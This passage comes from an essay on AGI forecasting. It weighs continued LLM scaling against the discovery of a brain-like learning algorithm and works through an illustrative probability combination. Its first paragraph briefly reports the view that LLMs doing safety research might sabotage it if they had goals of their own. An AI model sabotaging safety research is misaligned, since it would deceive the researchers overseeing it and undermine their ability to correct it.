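AI-assisted discovery would also change how sudden the result is. A commenter argued that LLMs would have to become as good as human researchers, perhaps much better, before they could invent a better paradigm, so the world would already be in upheaval when brain-like AI appeared. The *AI 2027* author who replied to Byrnes thought that such LLMs could probably do safety research as well, though they might sabotage it if they had goals of their own. Byrnes says he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

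### If existing methods get there first

These dates for a brain-like algorithm are dates for AGI only if nothing else leads to AGI first. Alexander expects any new paradigm to continue from wherever LLMs stop. As long as LLMs keep improving with scale, the large companies have little reason to risk money on something else. If that improvement ended, he thinks there would be a few months of confusion while the companies tried proposals they already had, and then progress would resume at its old rate. A few months seems optimistic, because it would be enough only if one of those proposals works, and the brain-based ones have a poor record so far.

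Byrnes said in 2025 that no amount of scale, extra training or supporting software would get LLMs to superintelligence. He declined to argue for this and expected events to settle it "quite soon". They haven't yet, but LLMs have improved so much since then that anyone who shared his confidence should now be less confident.

A forecaster can combine the two routes without deciding between them. Suppose LLMs and their descendants have a 60 per cent chance of reaching AGI within 25 years (the number is only for illustration), and take the 34 per cent from the table for the brain's algorithm. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

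1 − 0.40 × 0.66 = 0.74

The brain-like route adds 14 percentage points to the total. A reader close to Byrnes's view might give LLMs only a 5 per cent chance, in which case the brain-like route adds 32 points and accounts for nearly the whole forecast. Most of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive therefore comes from the estimate for LLMs, and better knowledge of the brain can do little to resolve it.

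The LLM and brain-like routes to AGI affect each other. If LLMs stalled, some of the money and talent now devoted to them would move to alternatives, which would speed up the brain-like route. If LLMs succeeded, the first AGIs could take over the search for a more efficient learning algorithm. They might then find the brain's algorithm, or a better one, within a few years, even if neuroscientists had been making slow progress.
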